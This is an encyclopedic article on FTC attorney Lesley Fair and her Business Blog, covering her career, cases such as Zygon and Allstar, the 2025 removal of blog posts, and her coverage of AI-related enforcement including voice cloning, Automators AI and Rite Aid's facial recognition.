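# Lesley Fair: FTC attorney and Business Blog author

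## Fair's career and the law behind it

Lesley Fair is an American lawyer who worked for 37 years in the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. She retired in 2024 as a senior attorney. The Bureau started its Business Blog in 2010 for companies and their lawyers, and Fair was its main writer for most of the years since then.

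People read the blog to learn what the FTC's cases against individual companies mean for other businesses. Much of the agency's work consists of accusing a company of breaking the law, often settling with it, and publishing the papers. A settlement binds only that company, but a competitor with similar products or ads has reason to learn from it. The papers are long and difficult, and a blog post by someone inside the agency spares the competitor much of that reading. When the FTC settled with the phone maker HTC over security flaws in its software, Fair wrote one post on the story behind the case and another with six points for other companies. Such posts are staff guidance, informal advice from FTC employees that does not bind the Commission or the public. A company that follows one is relying on a well-informed opinion, but the Commission may disagree with it.

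### The law

The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection investigates and sues over deceptive and unfair business practices. Its basic authority is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Fair's outline *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (2019) lists alongside it Sections 12 to 15 of the act, which deal with misleading claims for food, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics.

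Section 5 is short and general, which Fair considered its strength. She told the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in *Lesley Fair of the FTC* (2010), that she could not think of an innovation in advertising, including social media, that its 23 words had failed to cover. She doubted that advertising law had any real emerging trends. The first volume of the FTC's reports already described rayon being sold as "cilk" and a vacuum cleaner company that in 1917 published a supposedly independent review praising its own brand.

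That is an enforcer's view, and a law this general is less comfortable for the people who have to obey it. Speaking for the think tank TechFreedom, Andy Jung (2024) pointed out in *FTC Open Meeting November 14 2024* that the FTC regulated business practices involving artificial intelligence only through enforcement actions and a handful of blog posts and statements. In that situation, lawyers advising clients will read the blog posts closely, whether or not they are binding.

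The posts rely on legal terms such as deception and unfairness. Deception is a claim or omission likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. In a 2006 talk to business students, Fair gave the example of a carmaker that offered a lease at "zero down" but charged a lease inception fee (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2006). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, even if it involves no misleading claim. Jung's example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the FTC barred from using in-store facial recognition that the agency considered biased.

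Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have for an objective claim when making it. For example, the seller of a headset that supposedly teaches French overnight needs that evidence before the ad runs. Fair told the Maryland students that the FTC takes objective claims more seriously than mere exaggeration, or "puffery".

In a complaint, the FTC sets out its allegations, which are not findings. In the HTC case, it alleged that the company had itself introduced the security flaws while customizing the operating systems on its phones. A consent order is a settlement that has the force of an order and binds only the parties named in it. When the FTC settled with a seller of learning headsets in 1996, the order covered that company and its owner, while other sellers of such devices were subject only to Section 5.

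### From Texas to Washington

Fair went to high school in Alexandria, Virginia. Her GW Law faculty page, *Lesley Fair*, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Notre Dame and a law degree from the University of Texas.

When Tushnet asked Fair how she got into advertising law, Fair gave a joking answer and a serious one. The joking answer was about second grade, when a teacher made a television out of a refrigerator box and had the class advertise made-up products. Fair pitched a headache remedy called End-A-Pain. The serious answer was that during law school she worked at the state headquarters of the legal services programs in Texas, where she became interested in landlords who would not fix the heat, used-car dealers who ignored their own warranties, and payday lenders who charged soldiers enormous rates. When she heard of a vacancy in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, she thought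 it was her dream job, and 25 years later she still thought so.

After law school, Fair clerked for Fred Shannon, a federal trial judge in the Western District of Texas, and then worked in New Orleans as staff counsel to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. She was also a fellow at Georgetown University law school's Appellate Litigation Clinical Program, which handles real appeals.

Fair also practiced criminal law and appeared before the Supreme Court in *Murray v. Carrier*, according to the Smith School and *Ms. Lesley A. Fair*, a biography from The Washington Campus, a program where she taught. Virginia had convicted Clifford Carrier of rape and abduction. His lawyer had asked to see the victim's statements to the police, and the trial court refused. The lawyer listed that refusal in the notice of appeal but left it out of the petition for appeal, which forfeited the claim under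 Virginia law. O'Connor (1986), in *Murray, Director, Virginia Department of Corrections v. Carrier*, framed the question as whether a competent lawyer's inadvertent mistake lets a prisoner raise the forfeited claim in federal court. The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit, which had held that it might in some circumstances.

Fair did not argue the case, so "appeared" could mislead. The transcript of the January 21, 1986 argument, the Supreme Court's *Murray v. Carrier* (1986), lists three advocates, with Sherman Cohn speaking for Carrier. The published opinion adds only Steven Goldblatt on Carrier's brief. Goldblatt is probably the link to Fair. In another appeal that year, Murnaghan (1986) identified him as the director of the Georgetown clinic, and the list of counsel included one of the clinic's fellows and two students. Fair most likely worked on *Carrier* as a fellow, in a role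 that the Court's own records do not show.

### The 1996 internet case

Fair investigated false advertising at the FTC. The Washington Campus mentions "one of the FTC's first Internet advertising cases in 1996" without naming it. It was almost certainly the case against Zygon International, a company in Redmond, Washington. The FTC's official complaint, *Zygon International, Inc., et al* (1996), lists Dean C. Forbes and Lesley Anne Fair as the Commission's lawyers, and its exhibits include a web page dated January 1996.

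The claim to be one of the first also holds up. The FTC's own list, *Commission Enforcement Actions Involving the Internet and Online Services* (2003), begins with a 1994 suit over a $99 credit repair kit on America Online and puts Zygon fourteenth. Zygon came slightly earlier than that position suggests, since the list groups cases by type and the two entries just above it are from May and June 1996, after Zygon had agreed to settle. Most of the earlier entries concern credit repair or get-rich schemes. Zygon sold consumer products and advertised them in magazines and a mail-order catalog as well as on its home page.

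Zygon's main product was the Learning Machine, a headset with flashing lights that plugged into a CD player. The company advertised in *USA Today*, *Omni*, USAir's in-flight magazine and elsewhere, promising that users could learn foreign languages overnight, quadruple their reading speed or quit smoking. A second device, the SuperMind, supposedly gave the benefit of eight hours' sleep in twenty minutes. Zygon also sold pills for memory, fat burning and better eyesight.

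The complaint shows how substantiation works in practice. The FTC's lawyers quoted the ads and then listed the claims that Zygon had made in them, "directly or by implication". They alleged that by making those claims, Zygon had also represented that it had a reasonable basis for them, and that this representation was false because it had no such basis. With the charge in this form, the FTC had to show only that Zygon lacked the evidence, not that a headset cannot teach anyone French overnight.

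Zygon had cited tests at the University of California in which 20 students learned 1,800 words of Bulgarian in 120 hours. The FTC alleged that those tests did not prove Zygon's claims about the SuperMind. It also alleged that many customers who returned products under the 30-day money-back guarantee got their refunds late or not at all.

Zygon and its owner, Dane Spotts, settled without admitting that they had broken the law. In an April 1996 news release, the FTC announced that they would pay up to $195,000 in refunds. Under the FTC's *Zygon International, Inc.; Dane Spotts; Proposed Consent Agreement* (1996), $45,000 of that was to be held in a second escrow account and returned to Zygon if the first $150,000 covered the refunds. The agreement also barred Zygon and Spotts from making claims about the performance or safety of any current or future product without reliable evidence. For health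 claims, the evidence had to be scientific, which the agreement defined as research that qualified people carry out objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

The Commission voted 5–0 to put the deal out for 60 days of public comment and made it final on September 24, 1996. From then on each violation could cost $10,000 in civil penalties.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Fair's own work. The April release lists her as one of three staff contacts, and the attorneys general of four states and a California district attorney also took part in the investigation. The FTC's September notice of the final order lists Fair (with her first name misspelled) as the only contact.

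### Business education and retirement

By 2010 Fair had moved from bringing cases to explaining them. Tushnet introduced her that August as a specialist in industry education and compliance at the Division of Consumer & Business Education. She probably changed divisions between 2000 and 2010, because an earlier edition of her outline, Fair (2000), in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, came from the staff of the Division of Advertising Practices. She kept an investigator's outlook. When Tushnet asked what mistake advertisers most often make in dealing with the FTC, Fair said they are not candid with the staff from the start.

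She also helped bring new lawyers into the Bureau. Carolyn Hann, a colleague, remembers knocking on a door at the FTC shortly before starting law school and, within minutes, meeting Fair, who was then running the Bureau's summer law clerk program. Fair told Tushnet that she used to start by asking applicants which ad had made them think the FTC should investigate, and that a surprising number had no answer.

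Her departure became public on September 16, 2024, when Samuel Levine, the Bureau's director, published a Business Blog post titled "Fair…well, farewell" and declared the date Lesley Fair Day. Levine praised her mentorship of other attorneys and her policy of "carpe podium", a pun on *carpe diem* that referred to how seldom she turned down a chance to speak. In *A Record of Results for American Consumers*, a speech to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body that same day, Levine (2024) joked that the declaration might violate the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand its powers to agencies. Levine thanked Fair for her "outstanding stewardship" of the blog and for her advice to lawyers, student fellows and Bureau directors. A boss's farewell is bound to be generous, but this one shows which parts of her job Levine chose to single out, starting with the blog.

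Two months later, the American Bar Association's antitrust podcast, Our Curious Amalgam, released an episode about her career. The notes to *Who Is Lesley Fair?* (2024), dated November 11, list her as a former senior attorney and repeat an unattributed description of her as "the voice of the FTC". The hosts also discussed her work with the Janet Steiger Fellowship, through which the association encourages law students to go into government service.

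Accounts of how long she served differ slightly. The podcast notes list 37 years in the Bureau, while Levine spoke of "nearly four decades" at the FTC. Fair herself put the figure at 25 years in August 2010, which would make about 39 by the time she left. She may have been rounding up in 2010, or the podcast's hosts may have counted differently.

Fair has continued to discuss the agency since then. The law firm BakerHostetler interviewed her about her time there for a podcast series, *You Have Lesley Fair Notice*. When the FTC attorney Michael Atleson left for a law firm in June 2025, Weingarten (2025) quoted an email from Fair comparing him to the football star Earl Campbell in *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper*.

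## How Fair turned a case into a Business Blog post

The Business Blog began in 2010 with a promise of "a minimum of ho-hum, a maximum of how-to". The FTC recalled that promise in March 2018, in a post marking more than 1,000 entries. By then the blog had run a rap about lice, a parody of Poe and a disco-themed guide to employers' duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The aim was to be "scrupulously accurate about the law" and still have readers ask whether it was really a government blog. According to the 2018 post, case precedents and citations had their place, but an informal voice worked better for some conversations with businesses.

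The blog had other writers, but Fair wrote nearly all of its posts in the early years. Her byline is on all ten posts in one stretch of the FTC's blog list from 2011, and on nine of ten in a later stretch from around the time of the Facebook privacy settlement. Advertising lawyers writing on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, credited her with launching the FTC's business blogs. Two readers who commented on the anniversary post congratulated "Lesley" on reaching 1,000.

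### The method

Fair does not seem to have published an account of how she wrote the posts. In her 2010 interview with Tushnet, she talked about cases and careers but not writing. The method described here is therefore inferred from posts with her byline.

Most of Fair's posts include bullet points about the allegations and "tips and takeaways". In "Mess ipsa loquitor?", her post on the case against Craig Brittain, she warned readers that she would include neither. The post is on the FTC's list from early 2015.

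Fair started with an allegation that other companies had reason to worry about. Upromise, a college savings program, had offered a toolbar that allegedly collected users' personal information without adequately telling them. Fair wrote that the settlement applied only to Upromise, but that other companies could learn from "someone else's alleged misstep". She made the same point about Facebook's settlement, adding Bob Dylan's line about not needing a weatherman. Sometimes she drew a lesson from a case that had no settlement. When FTC staff closed an investigation of Hyundai, she recommended their letter to companies that used bloggers in their marketing.

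Fair then added a familiar reference, often from a film or a song. In 2019 she opened a post about contracts that forbid customers to post bad reviews with "gag me with a spoon", from Moon Unit Zappa's song "Valley Girl" (FTC list, 2019). The reference works because lawyers call such terms gag clauses. Her piece on the data broker X-Mode, which she also published at New York University, begins like a thriller, with a stranger tailing someone to a doctor's office or a place of worship. The FTC alleged that X-Mode's location data made roughly this kind of tracking possible. Other openings were less effective. "Nitro in the trunk?", on the FTC's 2011 list, starts with the plot of *The Wages of Fear*, and a reader in a hurry might have stopped before reaching the legal discussion.

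In *$20 million FTC settlement addresses Microsoft Xbox illegal collection of kids’ data*, Fair (2023) explained a case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. She went through Microsoft's sign-up process step by step because the order of the steps was the problem. Microsoft allegedly asked for a name, an email address and, until late 2021, a phone number, even from users who had just given an age under 13, and involved their parents only afterward.

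Fair then described the proposed order. If a parent did not consent, Microsoft would have to delete, within two weeks, the information it had collected to get that consent. It would also have to tell game publishers when a user was a child. She ended with four lessons, including advice to walk through default settings as a parent or child would, and referred readers to the complaint for details.

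### "When BOGO is a no-go"

Fair's March 2015 post on "buy one, get one free" offers drew on a 16-page complaint against Allstar Marketing Group, which sold the Snuggie, a blanket with sleeves. The post's main example was Magic Mesh, a door screen also sold by Allstar. The television commercial offered the screen for "just $19.95" and promised to double the order for buyers who paid separate processing and handling. The announcer described this as two screens for "less than $10 each".

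The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) gives the full price. Allstar charged $7.95 in processing and handling for each screen, including the "free" second one, which buyers could not decline. The cheapest order therefore cost $19.95 plus two fees of $7.95, or $35.85, which is almost $18 a screen.

Fair kept this calculation intact, and it is the best part of the post because a reader can check the sum and see what was wrong with the offer without knowing any law. She also kept the most telling details of the telephone ordering system. It took a caller's card number before asking about quantity, announced an order for one "set", and then offered "additional sets". Some callers who wanted one set pressed 1 and ended up with two sets, or four screens. Allstar allegedly charged some people who had hung up mid-call. Its money-back guarantee excluded processing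 and handling, so a buyer who returned the first pair of screens would still lose $15.90.

Fair simplified the legal charges. The FTC had brought five counts: one for billing without consent, which it called unfair, one for failing to disclose the terms, which it called deceptive, and three for alleged violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a regulation on selling by phone. Fair described the conduct behind these counts but did not mention that one rested on unfairness and another on deception, a distinction a lawyer might want but a marketing manager could do without.

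Fair also reduced the FTC's ten paragraphs on the online ordering process to one sentence, which said that it was no clearer. On the website for the Forever Comfy cushion, two cushions cost $19.95 plus two fees of $9.95, or $39.85, and the site gave the fee amount only in fine print at the bottom of the page. Customers didn't see a total until they could no longer edit or cancel the order online. A reader who sold only through a website would have found this half of the case more useful.

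Fair's largest omission was the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, which requires Allstar to disclose the number of products, all fees and costs, and all material conditions before asking customers for billing information. Those requirements are close to a ready-made checklist for any seller. Fair also did not mention that Allstar neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Her four lessons were vaguer: not hiding a transaction behind "free" claims, making automated prompts easy to understand, following the telemarketing rule when selling extras, and remembering that the states and the FTC work together.

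Summarizing an order can change its terms, so readers who needed the exact wording had to read the order itself. In its news release on the case, the FTC said Allstar had to get customers' "written consent" before billing them. The order requires "express informed consent" and does not mention writing, a difference that matters to a company taking orders by phone.

Fair's $8 million figure combined $7.5 million for the FTC with $500,000 for New York State. AARP's *FTC Crackdown on 'Buy-One-Get-One-Free' Scam Pays Off* (2018) later reported $7.2 million in refund checks for a promotion that involved about 218,000 consumers. The average is about $33 per consumer, slightly less than the price of one pair of screens.

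### Where a post can mislead

An informal voice makes a post easier to read, but a joke can take the place of a point of law. In "Calling all cards", on an early FTC blog list, Fair expressed the rule that fine print does not rescue a misleading claim as "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away." In the Allstar post, she wrote that selling extras by telemarketing "ups your compliance ante", but the pun leaves out an important detail. The Telemarketing Sales Rule generally exempts calls that customers make in response to an ad, but not extras that the seller pitches during the call. A company that only answers the phone could easily assume that the rule did not apply to it. Fair recommended the FTC's guide to the rule without explaining why such a company needed it.

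Fair used legal citations when the details called for them. Her Xbox post cites four provisions of the COPPA Rule by number, because a company that runs a service for children has to comply with each one. The Allstar post has no section numbers and probably didn't need any.

Fair also had to decide how much of a case to fit into one post. In 2011 she wrote four about the FTC's settlement with Google over Buzz, a social network that Google had launched inside Gmail. She started with the company's privacy promises, then discussed users who had declined Buzz but were enrolled in parts of it anyway. The third post dealt with privacy commitments across borders, and the fourth with the changes that the settlement required. Using four posts gave her room to explain the order, though a busy reader might see only one part. Allstar's sales pitch was simple enough for a single post, but that post could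 also have included a paragraph on the order.

Some readers mistook the FTC's allegations for findings. The watchdog group Truth in Advertising quoted Fair's Allstar post accurately in *The Cost of Doing Business*, but wrote that the FTC had "found" the offers misleading. AARP used the same verb. The Commission files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law, and no court ruled on whether Allstar had. Fair's style may have contributed to the confusion. She attributed the accusations to the FTC at the start and several times later, but in between she wrote sentences such as "At no time did Allstar tell people how many products they ordered", which lawyers read as allegations but other people may not.

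People who write about a settlement can also present it as a rule. After the Rite Aid case, the privacy group EPIC published *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, which listed steps that companies using AI with sensitive data "must" take, based on what the FTC had "made clear" in its enforcement actions, blog posts and public statements. Some of those steps may follow from Section 5, but not from the settlement or the posts alone. The law firm WilmerHale was more careful in *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). It told clients they could expect the agency to keep relying on its broad view of unfairness, which is the kind of prediction a settlement supports well.

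### How far a company can rely on a post

A company can't rely much on FTC staff advice as a defense, because the FTC's rules of practice let the Commission rescind that advice and still bring a case. A company that wants more protection can request an advisory opinion from the Commission itself.

Fair's posts were best used to find the law that applied, as the Allstar case shows. The Telemarketing Sales Rule requires telemarketers generally to disclose the total cost of an extra before a phone customer agrees to pay. Allstar's order goes further, requiring the disclosure before the company even asks for a card number. It is prudent for other sellers to do the same, but the rule does not require it.

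It would also be a mistake to ignore guidance because it is not binding. King & Spalding's *FTC Announces First Enforcement of the Health Breach Notification Rule* (2023) describes how the FTC interpreted a 2009 rule on breaches of health records broadly in later business guidance, including a 2021 policy statement. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, when violations could carry penalties of up to $50,120 each. The policy statement had more weight than a blog post because it came from the Commission, but a company that had read it would have known to expect enforcement.

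Critics such as Jung, who complained that the FTC regulated AI through cases and a few blog posts, object to this way of making policy. The objection is strongest when a case rests on a new legal theory. A company may settle simply because fighting would cost more, so no judge tests the theory. Agency staff then present the case as a lesson for the whole industry, and other companies change their behavior even though neither Congress nor the Commission has written a rule.

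Commissioner Andrew Ferguson came close to this argument in a 2024 dissent, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The case concerned Rytr, which provides an AI writing tool. According to JD Supra's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*, Ferguson thought the FTC was overextending its powers by punishing a company for a tool with legitimate uses because someone might use it to deceive. He also warned that this could stifle innovation. The dissent did not discuss blogging, but a clear and popular post about a case will spread any error in the theory behind it.

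One argument for the blog is that companies are better off with a warning. The FTC's anniversary post listed compliance guidance alongside enforcement as part of the agency's job. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted in *When the FTC Says AI Stands for Allegedly Inaccurate* that a case over AI-related earnings claims had followed public statements and informal guidance on the subject. Without the blog, companies that could not afford a specialist lawyer would know less about the settlements.

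The reply is convincing for cases like Allstar's, where the duty to tell customers what they will pay was old and clear, and Fair was only explaining it. It is weaker for cases that test the limits of Section 5. Fair accurately reminded readers that a settlement binds one company, but she did not tell them how likely the legal theory behind it was to survive, which can change with the Commission's membership. According to Proskauer's *FTC Focus*, the Commission in 2026 was redefining which theories it considered legally sustainable, so advice from a few years earlier could be out of date even where the statute was the same.

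### The removed posts

In March 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC took down its business guidance posts from President Joe Biden's term. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reported that more than 300 posts were gone and that the blog had nothing dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025. That gap covers at least Fair's last three and a half years on the blog. Her posts on Allstar and Google predate it.

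The Xbox post is the clearest example of a removed post by Fair, because Shoreline Area News, a local news site, had reprinted it in June 2023 with the byline "By Lesley Fair, FTC". New York University's site has nine more pieces under her name from 2023 and 2024, apparently reprinted from the blog. Their subjects include Ring's cameras, Amazon Prime subscriptions, the cryptocurrency company Celsius, Rite Aid, and the location-data companies X-Mode and InMarket. Fair did not write every well-known post from those years. Biometric Update's *US feds to biometrics collectors knock it off we mean it* names Elisa Jillson, another FTC attorney, as the author of the post about Alexa, Ring, and training algorithms on customers' data.

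Hughes (2025), in *US FTC’s guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority*, reported on April 28 that eight posts on children's privacy had returned, including the one on Xbox, which is again on the FTC's website. By December 2026, the FTC's blog list also included three of Fair's posts from the winter of 2023–24, on identity theft, job scams and funeral homes that failed to give prices over the phone, but not her posts from that winter on X-Mode and InMarket. The three restored posts cover less contentious subjects than the sale of location data, but they are too few to establish a policy. Removals continued after the first restorations. Common Dreams reported in October 2025 that a post by the FTC's technology and advertising staff now led to an error message.

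The New York University site has the X-Mode and InMarket posts. The Xbox post also survives as *$20 million FTC settlement addresses Microsoft Xbox illegal collection of kids’ data* on the website of ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies. The ACLU of Massachusetts has a copy of the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), posted the month Fair's retirement became public, though her authorship is unconfirmed. The University of North Texas captured the FTC's *Business Blog* in January 2021, before nearly all of the removed posts were published. None of these organizations needed the FTC's permission to keep copies. In its 2018 anniversary post, the FTC told readers that almost everything on its website was in the public domain and that it was delighted when others shared it.

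## How AI cases entered Fair's coverage

Speaking about advertising in the 2010 interview with Tushnet, Fair said that Section 5 had "seamlessly applied" to television, the internet and social media. She made a broader claim in a 2023 post on the cryptocurrency company Celsius, telling the industry to ignore "wild west" talk because established consumer protection standards applied to new sectors "with full force".

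AI is a good test of both claims. Some companies in the FTC's AI cases only used the term "AI" to sell something, which is a familiar kind of advertising. Others used AI on people who had never seen an ad for it, and the law is harder to apply to those companies.

### Voice cloning

Fair was writing about AI by November 2019, when she announced an FTC workshop on voice cloning, which uses software to copy a real person's voice. Her byline is on that post in the FTC's blog list from the time, and on two more in the list from January 2020. Researchers could already make a near-perfect copy from a recording of less than five seconds, according to the FTC's event page, *You Don't Say* (2020).

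Fair opened the FTC's November post with people who have lost the ability to speak and might get a digital version of their own voice. She then turned to the family emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and the CEO scam, in which a caller pretends to be a company boss and tells an employee to transfer money. These scams were already costing consumers millions of dollars a year, and Fair asked what would happen if the caller sounded like the relative or boss.

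Fair did not mention Section 5, but her examples fit her view of it. A scammer who clones a voice is still lying to get money, even though the clone makes the lie more convincing. The posts were more invitations to a webcast than advice. Companies could learn from them about the danger and how to watch, but not what to do about a suspicious call.

Fair summarized the workshop's agenda in the FTC's second post, including a panel on authentication, detection and mitigation. Those are technical problems, and a ban on deception does not help a grandparent who cannot tell that the voice is fake. The FTC later ran a competition for technical ways to prevent voice cloning, detect it during a call or identify it afterward. It announced four winners in April 2024, according to the FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024).

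The FTC also wanted stronger legal tools. In 2024 Fair wrote about its new rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses, which would let the agency recover money for victims or seek civil penalties. The rule is not specific to AI, but it suggests that the FTC can lack the remedies it wants even when Section 5 covers a fraud. Given its scope, the rule fits scams that impersonate a boss better than those that impersonate a grandchild.

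### Automators AI

In August 2023 Fair wrote about the FTC's lawsuit against Automators AI, a business that sold people online stores and promised that others would run them. Frankfurt Kurnit credited her with the joke that "AI" stood for "allegedly inaccurate". *Beware of Fraudulent Money Making AI Tools*, on the textile trade site New Cloth Market, appears to be a copy of her post but credits only the FTC.

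The scheme began in February 2020 under the name Empire Ecommerce, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023). A buyer became a "silent partner" in a store on Amazon or Walmart. Empire would choose the products, fill the orders and deal with customers in exchange for 35 percent of the profits. Buyers typically invested $10,000 to $125,000 up front and needed another $15,000 to $80,000 in working capital, usually from credit cards or loans.

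Empire promised monthly profit margins of 8 to 20 percent and claimed to use "AI machine learning" to increase revenue. One projection had a new store making at least $8,500 a month after 15 months. Several former employees told the FTC that the company had made up its projections.

The stores allegedly failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. When a customer ordered something from an Empire store on Amazon, Empire bought the item for less from another retailer, which shipped it to the customer. Amazon allows this practice, known as dropshipping, if the store identifies itself as the seller. The FTC alleged that Empire's stores routinely broke that rule and that Amazon suspended most of them within months, mainly over dropshipping and intellectual property violations. By June 2022, fewer than 10 percent of the stores were active and making sales. A suspension also froze the store's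 earnings, which left many store owners with card debts they could not pay. The FTC put the total harm at more than $22 million.

The owners sold Empire in November 2022 for $100,000 and started again two months later as Automators AI. The new packages cost $35,000 to $65,000. They also sold a coaching program, typically for $5,000, that they said would teach people to find products with AI and to write customer service scripts with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

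The FTC sued under three laws. It alleged under Section 5 that the earnings claims were false or unsupported. The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers who make such claims to give buyers a written statement that includes the number and percentage of earlier buyers who earned that much. Empire allegedly provided no statement, and an accurate one would have shown that virtually no earlier buyers had earned the claimed amount. The Consumer Review Fairness Act protects customers who want to review a business. Empire allegedly refused to give dissatisfied buyers a replacement store unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company.

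None of these charges depends on AI. As National Law Review's *The FTC and the Mere Mention of AI* (2023) pointed out, the FTC had not alleged any misuse of AI, or even that the defendants had used it. The defendants mentioned AI to explain how a store could make money without any work by its owner. Otherwise, the case looks much like the get-rich schemes on the FTC's list of internet cases from the 1990s.

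The FTC filed the case on August 8, 2023. ML Strategies dates the court's first order to August 11, and the temporary restraining order froze assets. The FTC had traced almost $7.5 million of the proceeds to a company that used it to buy a home. The owners later agreed to surrender millions in assets, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC's online list of AI cases and other material. The settlement also banned all the businesses and two of the owners for life from selling business opportunities or coaching programs that involve online stores.

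Fair drew three lessons from the case while it was at an early stage. Companies should check whether the Business Opportunity Rule covers them, remove contract terms that stop customers from giving honest opinions, and have proof for any claim about earnings, a requirement she called "FTC 101".

None of those lessons is about AI. That is a correct reading of the case, but it may not have been what every reader wanted. Frankfurt Kurnit thought most of the case was not very newsworthy but that advertisers should pay attention to the parts about AI. A software company drawn in by Fair's joke would have learned that it needed evidence, but not what kind it needed before calling a product "AI-powered".

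Fair was more careful about allegations here than in her Allstar post, attributing nearly every accusation to the FTC. She was less thorough about the money. The reprinted post gives a price of $10,000 to $125,000 but omits the working capital and the $22 million in alleged harm, so it understates what buyers had to risk.

Fair's colleague Michael Atleson, who wrote the blog's "AI and Your Business" series, gave more specific advice on AI. Mintz (2023) recommended his February 2023 post, "Keep your AI claims in check", to companies that wanted to avoid Automators' position. Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* reported his warning that some products might not work as advertised and that such false claims were the FTC's "bread and butter". Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023) covered a later post on generative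 AI, in which he cautioned companies against firing their AI ethics staff.

Atleson could warn companies about a practice before the FTC had sued anyone over it. Apart from the voice-cloning posts, Fair's confirmed writing on AI starts from a case and covers only fraud, privacy and surveillance. Fair has made no known public comment on wider risks, such as people losing control of very capable systems.

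### Rite Aid

The Rite Aid case is a harder test of Fair's view because the pharmacy chain was not selling AI. In December 2023, the FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition on its customers without reasonable safeguards. Fair wrote the Business Blog post about the case.

Earlier that year, she had written a post about a related case involving Amazon's Ring cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors access to videos from customers' bedrooms. Fair noted that the proposed order dealt with AI and biometric data as well as privacy. It is unconfirmed whether she wrote the posts on the photo app Everalbum, the children's weight-loss app Kurbo and the messaging app NGL.

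In the FTC's post on Rite Aid, Fair explained how the company's facial recognition system worked. Rite Aid used it from at least 2012 until 2020 in hundreds of stores, most of them in large urban areas. Employees uploaded pictures of people Rite Aid suspected of crimes in its stores, often poor-quality stills or phone photos. The watchlist included tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a shopper to someone on the list, employees got an alert on a company phone. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach the shopper, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

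The FTC's news release refers to thousands of false matches. Fair chose two examples that readers can judge without technical knowledge. Over five days, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx, set off over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99 percent of them in the Los Angeles area. Fair added that this picture accounted for nearly 5 percent of all the system's alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000.

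The FTC alleged that employees who relied on false alerts followed customers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front of relatives and coworkers. It also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. The contract expressly stated that the vendor made no promise of accuracy.

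The proposed settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Before using another automatic biometric system, it would need proof of accuracy, and it would have to notify the people it added to a watchlist. The FTC also charged Rite Aid with poorly overseeing vendors who handled personal data, which the company had been under orders to protect since 2010.

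Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations. In a statement quoted in Lawtrades' *Rite Aid faces backlash over tech*, the company described a pilot program in "a limited number of stores" that it had ended more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. This description is hard to reconcile with the FTC's figure of "hundreds" of stores, but the case settled, so no court had to decide between the two accounts. Fair's post did not include the company's reply.

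The main charge was unfairness, and the legal theory was also newer than the one in Automators. According to Mondaq's *The Crackdown Commences*, the FTC had brought privacy cases over AI but had not previously used Section 5 against other harms from it.

Fair did not explain the legal test for unfairness, but she gave facts relevant to part of it. Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal the system, so customers could hardly avoid it. She did not discuss whether the system had reduced theft or how the FTC had weighed that benefit. Her closing advice, to test and monitor such systems in real use, was sensible for any retailer, but a lawyer advising a client with a more accurate system would also have needed to know at what point the FTC considered such a system unfair.

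The three commissioners who voted for the case believed that Section 5 covered Rite Aid's conduct. All three were Democrats because the Republican seats were empty, so the vote did not show whether the theory had support in both parties. The FTC also sued late, more than three years after Rite Aid says it turned the system off.

### The argument for new statutes

Some critics think such surveillance needs its own laws. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the settlement but has consistently advocated a ban on facial recognition. It argued in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) that such surveillance can be harmful in any context. Section 5 is poorly suited to addressing that objection. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for using a badly tested system on poor-quality pictures, but a chain with excellent software and good pictures could still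 track every shopper.

The Everalbum case, which the FTC settled in 2021, is better evidence for the critics. Everalbum turned on facial recognition by default in its photo app. In 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union for permission, but most other users could not turn the feature off for about another year. The company apparently offered a choice where specific laws gave it a reason to. In its post on the case, the FTC said other jurisdictions were also considering limits on biometric data.

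For everyone else, the FTC relied on Everalbum's promise to users not to use facial recognition unless they enabled it. Without that promise, the agency would have had a much weaker deception case.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who had opened the voice-cloning workshop the year before, supported new legislation. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology* describes Chopra's plea for regulators around the world to restrict facial recognition. He also called it "unfortunate" that the FTC could not seek a monetary penalty for a first offense, even an egregious one.

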